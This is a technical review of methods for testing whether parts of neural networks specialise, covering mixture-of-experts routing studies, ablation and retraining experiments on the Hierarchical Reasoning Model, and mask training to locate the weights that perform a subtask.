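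The experts a model uses while reading a prompt can be a poor guide to those it uses while answering. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b while the model was reading. The patterns separated once it began to answer the question. They also found that keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 per cent on prompts, but by much more on text that included answers.

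The paper attributes the routing to the geometry of the hidden states. Because the router only multiplies and adds, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. The abstract claims that similar hidden states are also necessary for similar expert use, but the paper's own measurements on five models contradict that, since tokens with very different hidden states sometimes used the same experts. This can happen because an expert with router weights (1, 0), for example, gives the hidden states (2, 1) and (2, 50) the same score.

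A further experiment tested whether experts correspond to the content of a problem. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 language models had written for 30 mathematics competition problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, as did solutions to different problems by the same writer. Changing the writer therefore altered the routing about as much as changing the problem. Two solutions by the same writer to the same problem overlapped much more, so the problem still affected the routing.

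Even if experts respond to how a text is written, they may still have specific functions. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts handle narrow tasks rather than whole subjects. For instance, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Such an expert would be active whenever a writer used LaTeX, whatever the problem, which fits the results on the competition solutions.

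Herbst and colleagues selected 20 passages in which an expert had its largest effect on the hidden state and had a language model write a one-sentence description of the expert's role. In a separate call, the same model used the description to try to identify which of 20 new passages activated the expert. The expert was active in ten of them, and other experts were active in the other ten. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8, which is less impressive given that accepting every passage would score 0.67. Descriptions based on an expert's strongest effects may also miss what it does on ordinary tokens.

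They then tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. For example, an expert that completes stock phrases should act at the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word, but OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so this result often shows little more than that the router selected it. On sentences written for other experts, which give a more useful comparison, the router passed over the expert about 80 per cent of the time.

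Their statistical argument for narrow tasks is weaker. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence against broad subjects. But merging categories can never increase this measure, so finer clusters would tend to give higher scores anyway.

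### Neurons inside the experts

Individual neurons may be a better unit to examine than whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation among the hundreds or thousands of neurons in each expert. They scored each neuron on each kind of text, such as medicine or code, by combining the neuron's activity, its expert's routing weight and the size of the neuron's effect on the output. They then selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer.

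Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of the selected neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selection would give about 6 per cent. Some of the overlap could arise because the same experts were heavily used in both samples, so Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert kept its number of selected neurons but the neurons were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher.

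Most experts had neurons for several kinds of text. Some had a disproportionate share of the neurons for one kind of text, and together these experts received more of the routing for that kind than for others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Researchers studying routing could therefore correctly report either a preference for certain subjects or a lack of clear boundaries.

The same study found that both the subject and the format of a text affect which neurons are selected. Within a single category, multiple-choice questions and free text shared about 35 per cent of the selected neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 per cent. Exam questions on law and chemistry have the same format, which may partly explain why the standing committee is stable.

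### Routing statistics and interventions

Most of these findings rest on observation. A router may select an expert that makes little difference, and the only way to find out is to change the model. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four common statistics, such as how often the router uses an expert, predict how much the model depends on that expert. At each of 200 places in a text, they ranked the active experts by one statistic, removed the highest-ranked, then the lowest-ranked, and compared the increase in loss. They did this for each statistic in five layers of each of three models, making 60 tests in all.

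None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. The average difference between the two removals was always less than 0.23 standard deviations. With 200 places per test, the tests could have missed small effects. The routing weight at the token itself did predict the damage in OLMoE's last layer, though not reliably elsewhere, so the method could detect an effect of about that size.

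One reason is redundancy. Engmann and colleagues removed several experts at once in six OLMoE layers. In five of them, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, which makes the correct next token at most about 8 per cent less likely. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats, making the correct token about 35 per cent less likely. Where nearly any removal is harmless, no statistic can do much better than chance.

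Wang, Xu and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When they disabled the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct exam answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. Engmann and colleagues tested the same model and found that its highest-ranked experts mattered no more than its lowest-ranked ones, but they removed one expert at one token, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues disabled a group throughout the text. Much of the fall came from questions that the model failed to answer at all, whose share rose from 3 to more than 35 per cent, so disabling the committee may have damaged the model's general ability to respond. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not test the effect of disabling equally busy experts outside the committee, so their result does not show that its members are special.

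The most direct evidence that single experts can have distinct roles comes from very small models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with about 80 million weights and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert responded to one direction in the hidden state and wrote along another. They inferred each expert's role from the words its output made more likely. About 15 per cent of the experts had a single clear topic, such as European capitals or words for time, while 65 per cent were at least partly mixed.

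Blocking one expert for time words reduced the probability of such words by 34 per cent, and blocking one for places reduced the probability of place names by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about a dozen of the many experts are active per token, so a random one is nearly always idle. Blocking another active expert would have been a fairer comparison.

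Replacing an expert's output gives stronger evidence. When Ternovtsii and Bilak did this to an expert for places, the probability of place words fell by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and did not change on other prompts. They also pushed the routing towards the expert for time words, which raised the probability of those words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts. This push changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so the increase cannot be attributed only to the time expert. They do not claim that these results hold for large models or for experts with a more complex structure.

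These results are easier to reconcile when each claim is considered separately. Experts can perform narrow tasks without having clear subjects, and the neurons for a subject can form a stable group spread over many experts. A model can also depend heavily on one expert for a particular word, yet lose little performance on average when researchers remove most of its active experts from an early layer. A report of "specialisation" therefore needs to state which unit the researchers examined, what text they used, and whether they altered the model or only observed it.

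### When unreadable experts are not a failure

A lack of readable experts counts against a design only if the designer intended the experts to be readable. Most mixture-of-experts models are meant to add weights without adding much computation, and load balancing helps by keeping those weights in use. Such a model can work as intended even if nobody can describe what any of its experts does.

Efficiency does require some specialisation, because experts that all learned the same function would waste the extra weights, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out. A suitable test for these models is therefore to check whether the experts duplicate one another. The redundancy in OLMoE's earlier layers is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the experts there are duplicates. Engmann and colleagues removed experts in one layer at a time, so other layers could compensate, and an average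 over ordinary text can hide an expert that matters only for rare tokens.

If a designer promises that one expert will handle law and another medicine, equal use of the experts is not evidence that they divide the work this way. The usual training rewards only accurate predictions and balanced load, so the designer would need to encourage the division in some other way, such as an extra objective or sparse links between subnetworks.

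## Removing or replacing a component to see whether the design matters

Removing experts from a trained language model shows how much that model depends on them, but not whether a model built without experts could do just as well. Testing that requires training one and comparing the scores. People often call both tests ablation. Here, ablation means disabling a part of a trained network, and retraining means training a new network without that part.

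The two tests can disagree even on the two-weight network. Training ended at w = v = 2.45, which gives the right output, 6x. If we set the first component's output to zero, the network outputs 0 for every input. If we bypass the component and send x straight to the second one, the network outputs 2.45x. Both ablations make the output wrong. But a new network with only the second component learns v = 6 and makes no errors, so the trained network depended on a component that the task doesn't require.

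A structure is unnecessary if networks retrained without it score just as well, but networks that have it may still use it. When ablating a component hurts performance, the network was using that component, though perhaps not for its intended job.

### A planner and a worker

Researchers have applied both tests to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-weight network that solves grid puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025). HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The high-level module, H, is meant for "slow, abstract planning", and the low-level module, L, for "rapid, detailed computations".

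Each module keeps a state, which is a list of numbers for every cell of the grid. If x is the encoded puzzle, the updates are:

L: z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

H: z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

One pass updates L and H in the order L, L, H, L, L, H, and an output layer then computes the answer from H's state. An outer loop repeats this pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous pass's final states. During training, each pass has its own loss and weight update.

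The modules have the same architecture and differ by design only in how often they update, what inputs they receive and whether the output layer reads their state. The loss does not reward planning in H.

With about 1,000 training examples per task, HRM solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5 per cent of a set of large mazes. It also scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and solved no Sudokus or mazes. But HRM introduced the two modules and the variable number of passes at the same time, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

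Wang and colleagues also looked for a division of labour inside the trained network. They measured how many directions each module's state varies in, using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. Equal variance along three directions gives 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for H and 30 for L, compared with 41 and 42 in an untrained copy.

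The control shows that training, not the update schedule alone, made the modules different. But the output layer reads the answer from H, so H's state has to vary from puzzle to puzzle even if it only stores the current answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They add that the results of forcing H to use fewer directions would be hard to interpret, because doing so could also disrupt training.

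### Training without the hierarchy

In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, less than on the public ones but still impressive for such a small model. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings, and it matched HRM when both used a single pass.

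The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and eight passes scored twice as high as one. Disabling the loop at test time again gave a different result from retraining without it. A network trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points more than a network trained with one. On these puzzles, the loop therefore helps mostly by changing what the network learns, and less by adding more computation at test time.

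ARC Prize also removed some of the training data. HRM trains on the example grids of the tasks it is tested on, though not on the test answers, and normally on 560 other tasks as well. Without those other tasks, it scored 31 per cent instead of 41, so about three quarters of its score did not depend on learning from them. HRM identifies each task by a label and cannot attempt a task whose label was not in its training data. Its developers told ARC Prize that, when training data were scarce, labels had worked much better than showing the model the examples.

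Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed H and gave L eight layers instead of four. On Sudoku, this version did as well as the original or slightly better, and it finished in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of chip. Rodrigues and Kang (September 2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a similar result. Two repeated transformers with a single state solved 51 and 48 per cent of 500 Sudokus, and the better one slightly outperformed HRM. A transformer that made only one pass solved almost none. The 51 and 48 per cent scores are slightly inflated, because they come from the point in training when each network did best on those same 500 puzzles.

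The two designs used different amounts of computation in all of these comparisons. One pass of HRM runs six updates of four layers each, or 24 layers, while the version by Ge and colleagues runs eight layers. That version matched HRM with a third of the layers, which strengthens the case against the hierarchy. In the ARC-AGI comparison, HRM's remaining lead of about 5 points could come from its extra computation.

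The schedule did make a difference, though. ARC Prize found that HRM did worse with more or fewer H and L steps than the original two of each. But changing the number of steps alters the total computation as well as the hierarchy, and the finding did not hold on Sudoku. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that going from two of each to three raised HRM's Sudoku score from 55.0 to 61.6 per cent. Among versions with 80 to 96 layers per pass, different schedules scored between 58.8 and 62.3 per cent. A cleaner test would keep the four L updates and two H updates and change only their order, for example to L, L, L, L, H, H.

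### What the smaller models kept

Jolicoeur-Martineau's own model, the Tiny Recursive Model, uses one two-layer network for both jobs. Its Sudoku version has 5 million weights and solved 87.4 per cent of the puzzles. With separate networks for H and L, it solved 82.4 per cent. However, the separate networks had twice as many weights in total, which makes it easier to memorise 1,000 training puzzles.

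Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, removed that difference by comparing shared and separate modules with equal numbers of weights. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life. The two were nearly equal on arithmetic puzzles. Two separate modules are therefore not generally better than one shared module.

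The Tiny Recursive Model still has two states, one that updates often and one that updates rarely. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them, the Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 71.9 per cent. The proposed explanation is that a single state has to hold both the current answer and the working that led to it.

In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got a single state to work. Their model solved 91.2 per cent of the Sudokus at the end of training. The Tiny Recursive Model, with the same number of weights and the same computation, reached 88.3 per cent at its best and then fell to 77.3. Each number s in the new model's state moves a fixed fraction a of the way towards the network's latest output o:

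s ← (1 − a)s + a·o

With a = 1, the latest output replaces the old value completely. With a = 1/49, the slowest rate, the number moves only about 2 per cent of the way. The output layer reads only the slower half of the numbers. Glass and colleagues retrained the model without each of these features:

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 91.2 |
| Output layer also reads the fast numbers | 86.9 |
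| All numbers move at the same rate, 1/7 | 81.9 |
| Every number takes the latest output (a = 1) | 55.0 |

The last version got 99.3 per cent of its training puzzles right, so it had mostly memorised them. The division into fast and slow parts seems to help, but Glass and colleagues argue that it helps by making memorisation harder, which is a different function from planning.

These results also show that a failure after retraining is weaker evidence than a success. In 2025, the score of 71.9 per cent suggested that the task required two states. A year later, a better way of training one state overturned that conclusion. As with Glasmachers's chains of modules, training had failed to find a solution that the structure allowed.

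The same caution applies to the strongest evidence in favour of the hierarchy. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compares models on text prediction. A model that repeated one block stalled at a loss of about 7.6 nats in all five runs, while a two-speed model, with fast and slow modules, reached 4.18. These losses mean the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 65, respectively. The first figure is so low that the single-block model may have failed to train. An ordinary transformer, whose layers do not share weights, slightly outperformed the two-speed model under the same training settings. Text prediction therefore does not require the hierarchy either, although the hierarchy may help when a model has to reuse the same weights.

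### An assumption that fails on easy puzzles

HRM's training method also assumes that the modules' states settle at a fixed point, where further updates change nothing. Wang and colleagues use this assumption to justify computing gradients through only the last update of each module, which saves memory.

Suppose a model's state is a single number z, and each update replaces z with z/2 + θ, where θ is a weight. The value settles at 2θ, so raising θ by 1 raises the result by 2. Counting only the last update gives an effect of 1, which has the right sign but half the true size. This argument assumes that z has settled when the calculation stops. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM relies on this assumption after only four updates, and that the states were still changing even in the longer runs that Wang and colleagues show. In the Tiny Recursive Model, following the gradient through a full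 cycle instead of only the last updates raised the Sudoku score from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption on the trained HRM. When the network solved a hard puzzle, later passes did not change the answer. They then gave it Sudokus that were complete except for one row or one cell. It kept a stable answer on only about 75 per cent of these. It often found the solution and then changed it, and sometimes it never found the solution, even with only one cell blank.

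The training set contained only very hard puzzles, so the network got little training in leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on simple puzzles and raised the score on hard ones from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. The architecture could therefore hold a solution, but the original training did not reliably produce this behaviour.

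Their study also contradicts the idea that HRM steadily refines its answer. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from pass to pass. On a single puzzle, it usually stays flat for many passes and then drops suddenly to zero, or never does. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behavior is closer to guessing than to reasoning. However, they treated H and L as one unit, so their results do not show how the two modules divide the work.

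### Disabling H and L in the trained network

Rodrigues and Kang did examine the two modules separately. They changed one state at a time in the published HRM, without retraining it. In some tests they set every number in the state to zero, and in others they replaced the state with one from a different puzzle. The table gives the percentage-point change in correct cells for Sudoku and in valid paths for mazes.

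| Change | Sudoku, H | Sudoku, L | Maze, H | Maze, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros at every pass | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeros at the last pass only | −26.0 | less than 1 point lost | −38.5 | at most 4.5 points lost |
| Another puzzle's state at the last pass | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | between −43 and −56 |

HRM's modules both contribute to its answers, even though a network without the hierarchy can match HRM on Sudoku. They divide the work, but their roles depend on the task rather than being fixed as planner and worker. On Sudoku, H holds the developing solution. Replacing H's state with one from another puzzle cut the share of correct cells from 78.3 to 11.6 per cent. That is about what the network would score by giving the other puzzle's solution, since two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about 11 per cent of cells. On mazes, L holds much of the route until H produces the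 final answer.

The maze results also depend on the metric. Setting H to zero at every pass lowered the share of correct cells by only 0.8 percentage points, because most cells are walls and open floor that the network copies. It also made about a third of the valid paths invalid.

### Why a single ablation can mislead

Redundancy can hide what a component does. Suppose two modules both compute 6x for positive x, and the network outputs the larger result. Removing either module doesn't change the output, so testing one module at a time would suggest that both are useless, even though the network needs at least one of them to produce an answer.

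In HRM, the redundancy is spread across passes. Setting L's state to zero before one pass lowers the Sudoku score by less than a point, probably because L can rebuild its state from the puzzle and H's state during that pass. Setting it to zero before every pass lowers the score by 19.3 points. A tester who tried only one pass at a time would conclude that L hardly matters. Components should therefore be tested in groups as well as individually, and over several steps if the network repeats its computation.

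Removing a component can also make it seem more important than it is, if the value that replaces its output never occurred in training. Suppose a component always outputs 10 or 11, and the next one computes 100 × (value − 10), which gives 0 or 100. Setting the first output to zero produces −1,000. Setting it to the average, 10.5, removes the same information but produces 50, which is off by only 50 in either case. Most of the damage from using zero therefore comes from the unfamiliar value, not from the missing information.

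Something similar may have happened in HRM. Setting H to zero only at the last pass did more damage than setting it to zero at every pass, on both Sudoku and mazes. A plausible reason is that the single change combined a blank H with an L state developed over 15 normal passes, which never happened in training. Lack of time to recover can't explain the difference, because the test at every pass also set H to zero at the last one. Freezing L at an early value, instead of setting it to zero, had almost no effect on Sudoku accuracy, which also suggests that some of the 19.3 points came from the zeros themselves.

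Swapping in a state from another puzzle avoids unusual values, since the network produced that state itself. The combination is still unusual, because the state does not match the puzzle or the other module's state. Swapping also tests whether the network uses a state, while blanking tests whether it can do without one. On mazes, the network performs fairly well with a blank L state but very badly with a misleading one, so it evidently uses L's state when it is available but can partly do without it.

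Rodrigues and Kang also removed smaller pieces than a whole state. Simple classifiers could read from either state whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, with about 88 per cent accuracy. But deleting the directions those classifiers used did no more harm than deleting random ones, so the states contained the information, but the network did not visibly depend on it there. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lost 3.6 points on Sudoku and 3.0 on mazes, while removing 50 random features lost 3.4 points on each. Neither difference was statistically significant.

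They read this as a sign that HRM spreads its computation across many features instead of concentrating it in a few. But they measured the losses against the untouched network, and converting a state to features and back introduces errors that would be the same whichever features they removed. In a version of HRM trained with fuller gradients, the losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points, as one would expect if the conversion caused nearly all the damage. Running the state through the autoencoder with no features removed would show how much of the loss the conversion doesn't explain.

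## Training a mask to find which weights do a job

Mask training starts with a job and searches for the weights that do it, whereas ablation removes a chosen part of the network to see what goes wrong. The tester freezes the trained network and uses gradient descent to choose a small set of weights that can do the job alone. If most of those weights lie in the module designed for the job, this is evidence that the network works as designed. The share must be well above what a random selection would give, which is about half for a module with half the network's weights.

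Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed the method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find out whether networks without designed modules form their own. Unlike the routing-based measures of specialisation, the method needs no router.

### How mask training works

The tester first picks a subtask, usually a subset of the original training examples. For a network that adds and multiplies, this could be the addition examples alone. Each weight then gets a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

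P(keep) = σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l))

Every l starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. At each training step, the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each weight, U₁ and U₂, and computes

s = σ(l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂))

It keeps the weight if s is above 0.5 and sets it to zero otherwise. For example, with l = 2.2 and U₂ = 0.9, U₁ = 0.5 gives s = 0.58, so the weight stays, while U₁ = 0.2 gives s = 0.37, so the weight becomes zero. The formula for s is called the Gumbel-sigmoid. Over many draws, the weight stays with probability σ(l), as intended, and s changes smoothly with l.

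Gradient descent needs that smoothness because a hard choice between 0 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives no direction for improvement. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by running the network with the hard choice but calculating the gradient as if the network had used s, so the gradient is only approximate.

The loss is the error on the subtask plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l's. The penalty pushes every l down equally hard, so a weight is kept only if removing it would raise the error enough to offset the penalty. After training, the tester deletes every weight whose probability is not above 0.5.

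The mask has to be binary because a continuous one could change what the weights compute. In the two-weight network, a continuous mask could appear to find the doubling component by rescaling the first weight, as the extra number c did. A binary mask can only keep a weight unchanged or remove it.

The choice of α affects the conclusions. If α is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights, and two subtasks seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the masks remove essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until performance dropped, then lowering it until the masked network recovered to, for example, 95 per cent of the original performance.

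### A network that learned addition twice

A modular network would use different weights for different functions, and the same weights each time it needs the same function. Csordás and colleagues call these properties specialisation and reuse.

To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, so that 70 + 50 gives 20. Each sum had its own input and output units. The network could have learned one adder and sent both pairs of numbers through it. The table shows accuracy for an LSTM and for a feedforward network, which has no memory and received one pair at a time. Random guessing would score 1 per cent.

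| Weights kept | LSTM, a + b (%) | LSTM, c + d (%) | Feedforward, a + b (%) | Feedforward, c + d (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except that mask | 2 | 100 | 20 | 94 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 99 | 2 | 92 | 21 |

The second row is weak evidence about reuse. The first sum doesn't need the weights that read c and d, so its mask deletes them, and the second sum would then fail even if the two shared an adder. The third row is more informative because the LSTM still got the second sum right every time after the researchers deleted everything in the first sum's mask. If both sums had depended on one adder, this deletion would have broken both. An LSTM that computes two sums at once might need two adders anyway, but the results were nearly the same when it received one pair at a time.

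In a further test, Csordás and colleagues deleted the first sum's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers whole. Both sums still worked about 90 per cent of the time, so the hidden layers contained spare ways to add. The two masks may simply have picked different ones, each of which could serve both sums.

A control makes it unlikely that mask training picked among spare weights at random, at least for the feedforward network. The researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, so that the hidden layers had the same task for both. The masks for the two sums then shared almost all their hidden weights, whereas random picks would have made them differ here too. The control also shows that the method can detect reuse.

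The result for specialisation was less clear. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, again modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, with an extra input specifying which one to perform.

| Weights kept | LSTM, addition (%) | LSTM, multiplication (%) | Feedforward, addition (%) | Feedforward, multiplication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for addition | 100 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
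| All except that mask | 2 | 6 | 13 | 69 |
| Mask for multiplication | 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 1 | 2 | 20 | 17 |

The weights in each mask could do only the operation that mask was trained for, so each operation needs some weights that the other doesn't. But deleting either mask's weights from the LSTM destroyed both operations, because they also share weights, especially in the input and output layers. The feedforward network still multiplied correctly 69 per cent of the time without the addition weights, so its operations were more separable. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which helps to explain why deleting its weights did more damage.

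The two experiments suggest that sharing depends more on whether functions use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they do the same thing. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is sending data to the right place. To reuse an adder, a network has to deliver both pairs of numbers to the same units in the same form, using only ordinary weights. Learning a second adder may be easier. A designer who wants several parts of a network to share one module therefore can't rely on training to make them share it.

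### Weights for particular cases

Csordás and colleagues also used masks to study SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If a network had a general rule for "twice", the mask should keep it, because "walk twice" would need it. But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the word JUMP.

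The researchers conclude that the networks had learned separate patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. They may be right, but the penalty also rewards a mask for deleting any weights that its training examples don't require. Translating "jump" on its own might take only a few of the weights that a general rule uses, and the mask could then delete the rest, leaving only the part that handles that case. The result shows that some weights matter only for the missing combinations, but not that the full network has no general rule.

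The same caution applies to their work on image classifiers. They trained a mask on CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes left out, while protecting that class's connections in the output layer from the mask. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent, and accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. When the missing class was airplanes, the masked network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also often have a blue background. However, training without airplanes rewards a mask for lowering the airplane score on every picture, since "airplane" is never the right answer. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from this rather than from removing weights specific to airplanes.

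### Separate wiring and separate functions

If training doesn't produce clean modules in an ordinary network, a designer might try to force them by limiting the connections between parts. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how few connections this takes. They built two densely connected subnetworks of 100 neurons each and gave each one a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each subnetwork could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

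Up to 10,000 links could run in each direction between the subnetworks. If p is the fraction of these links that exist, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

This is 0 when every link exists and 0.5 when none do. Béna and Goodman then measured functional specialisation in three ways.

For the first measure, they trained a mask to recognise one digit using 5 per cent of the network's weights, and counted how many of the kept weights lay in each subnetwork. If the first subnetwork contains 90 per cent of the weights in the mask for its own digit and 30 per cent of those in the mask for the other digit, its specialisation is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the subnetwork handles only its own digit, and 0 means that it handles both equally.

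The second measure was how well a subnetwork's output layer could identify one of the digits after being retrained. The layer received input from only five neurons. With input from the whole subnetwork, it did very well even if the subnetwork's recurrent weights were random, so its success didn't show what the subnetwork had learned in training. The third measure was the correlation between a subnetwork's internal states for pairs of inputs that shared one digit.

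All three measures of specialisation rose as the links became fewer, but only at extreme values. The retraining and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 links each way. The mask measure stayed low until Q was about 0.4, or 1,100 links. A network with Q = 0.35 looks quite modular on a wiring diagram, but its two halves could have almost no specialisation.

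The task may exaggerate the effect. It requires the subnetworks to exchange only one bit, so even 100 links provide far more capacity than necessary, and the spare capacity can carry details of the digits. A task that required more communication might allow specialisation with more links, but Béna and Goodman leave that question open.

A later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), replaced the masks with a test that disables one module, and found the same pattern in modules of 25 neurons. Modules specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, since knowing one then helps to predict the other. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. Specialisation could also fall sharply during a single run, as soon as densely linked modules began to exchange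 signals, so a module can pass a test at one step and fail it at the next.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports that concentrating the weights inside modules during training reduces accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles, so it is not a reliable remedy either.

### Masks can create functions

All of these results assume that a mask finds something the network already does, but choosing which weights to delete can also make the network do something new. Suppose a component multiplies its input by four random weights, 0.7, −1.2, 1.3 and 3.1, and adds the results, multiplying the input by 3.9 overall. Keeping only the first and third weights makes it double its input, although nobody trained it to. The number of possible masks grows quickly, from 16 with four weights to over a million with 20.

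In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took networks with random weights, which classify pictures no better than chance, and trained only a mask. The masked networks reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. Two changes raised these scores to 98.0 and 76.5 per cent. One gave all the weights in a layer the same size and kept only their random signs, and the other enlarged the kept weights to make up for the deleted ones. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7 and 78.3 per cent.

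Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained similar results on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Their method gives each weight a score and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer. With 30 per cent of its random weights, the network Wide ResNet-50 scored 73.3 per cent, the same as the smaller ResNet-34 with trained weights. The masks worked better in wider networks and when they kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks. There are 252 ways to keep five of ten weights, but only ten ways to keep one.

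The problem also arises in translation. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applied different masks to a single layer of random weights to make each layer of a translation model. With word representations from a trained model added, the masked model reached 98 per cent of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

### How to tell finding from creating

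The most direct check is to train the same kind of mask, with the same number of kept weights, on a random copy of the network. Béna and Goodman did this and found that masks worked substantially better on the trained networks. The difference between the two scores matters more than the trained network's score alone.

In a different check, Csordás and colleagues applied a trained mask to only about half of the layers. If masking had created a new computation, the masked half would probably not work with the unmasked half, which was trained on the original signals. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a very large feedforward network on the two-sum task with its early layers masked, though a smaller version of that network passed the check. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the large network combined several redundant routes, and that masking half the layers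 cut these partway through.

They also trained two masks with different random choices for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The weights that both masks kept made up 93 per cent of those that either kept. This shows that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't by itself rule out that training the mask created the function instead of finding it, because nobody reported the same figure for random networks.

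Deleting the mask's weights from the full network gives stronger evidence if the network loses the subtask but keeps its other abilities. A random network can't pass this test because it can't do the subtask to begin with. If the mask has created a route that the trained network doesn't use, deleting those weights shouldn't have this effect. Like other ablations, this test can still miss a real function when other weights can do the same job, as happened with the spare adders.

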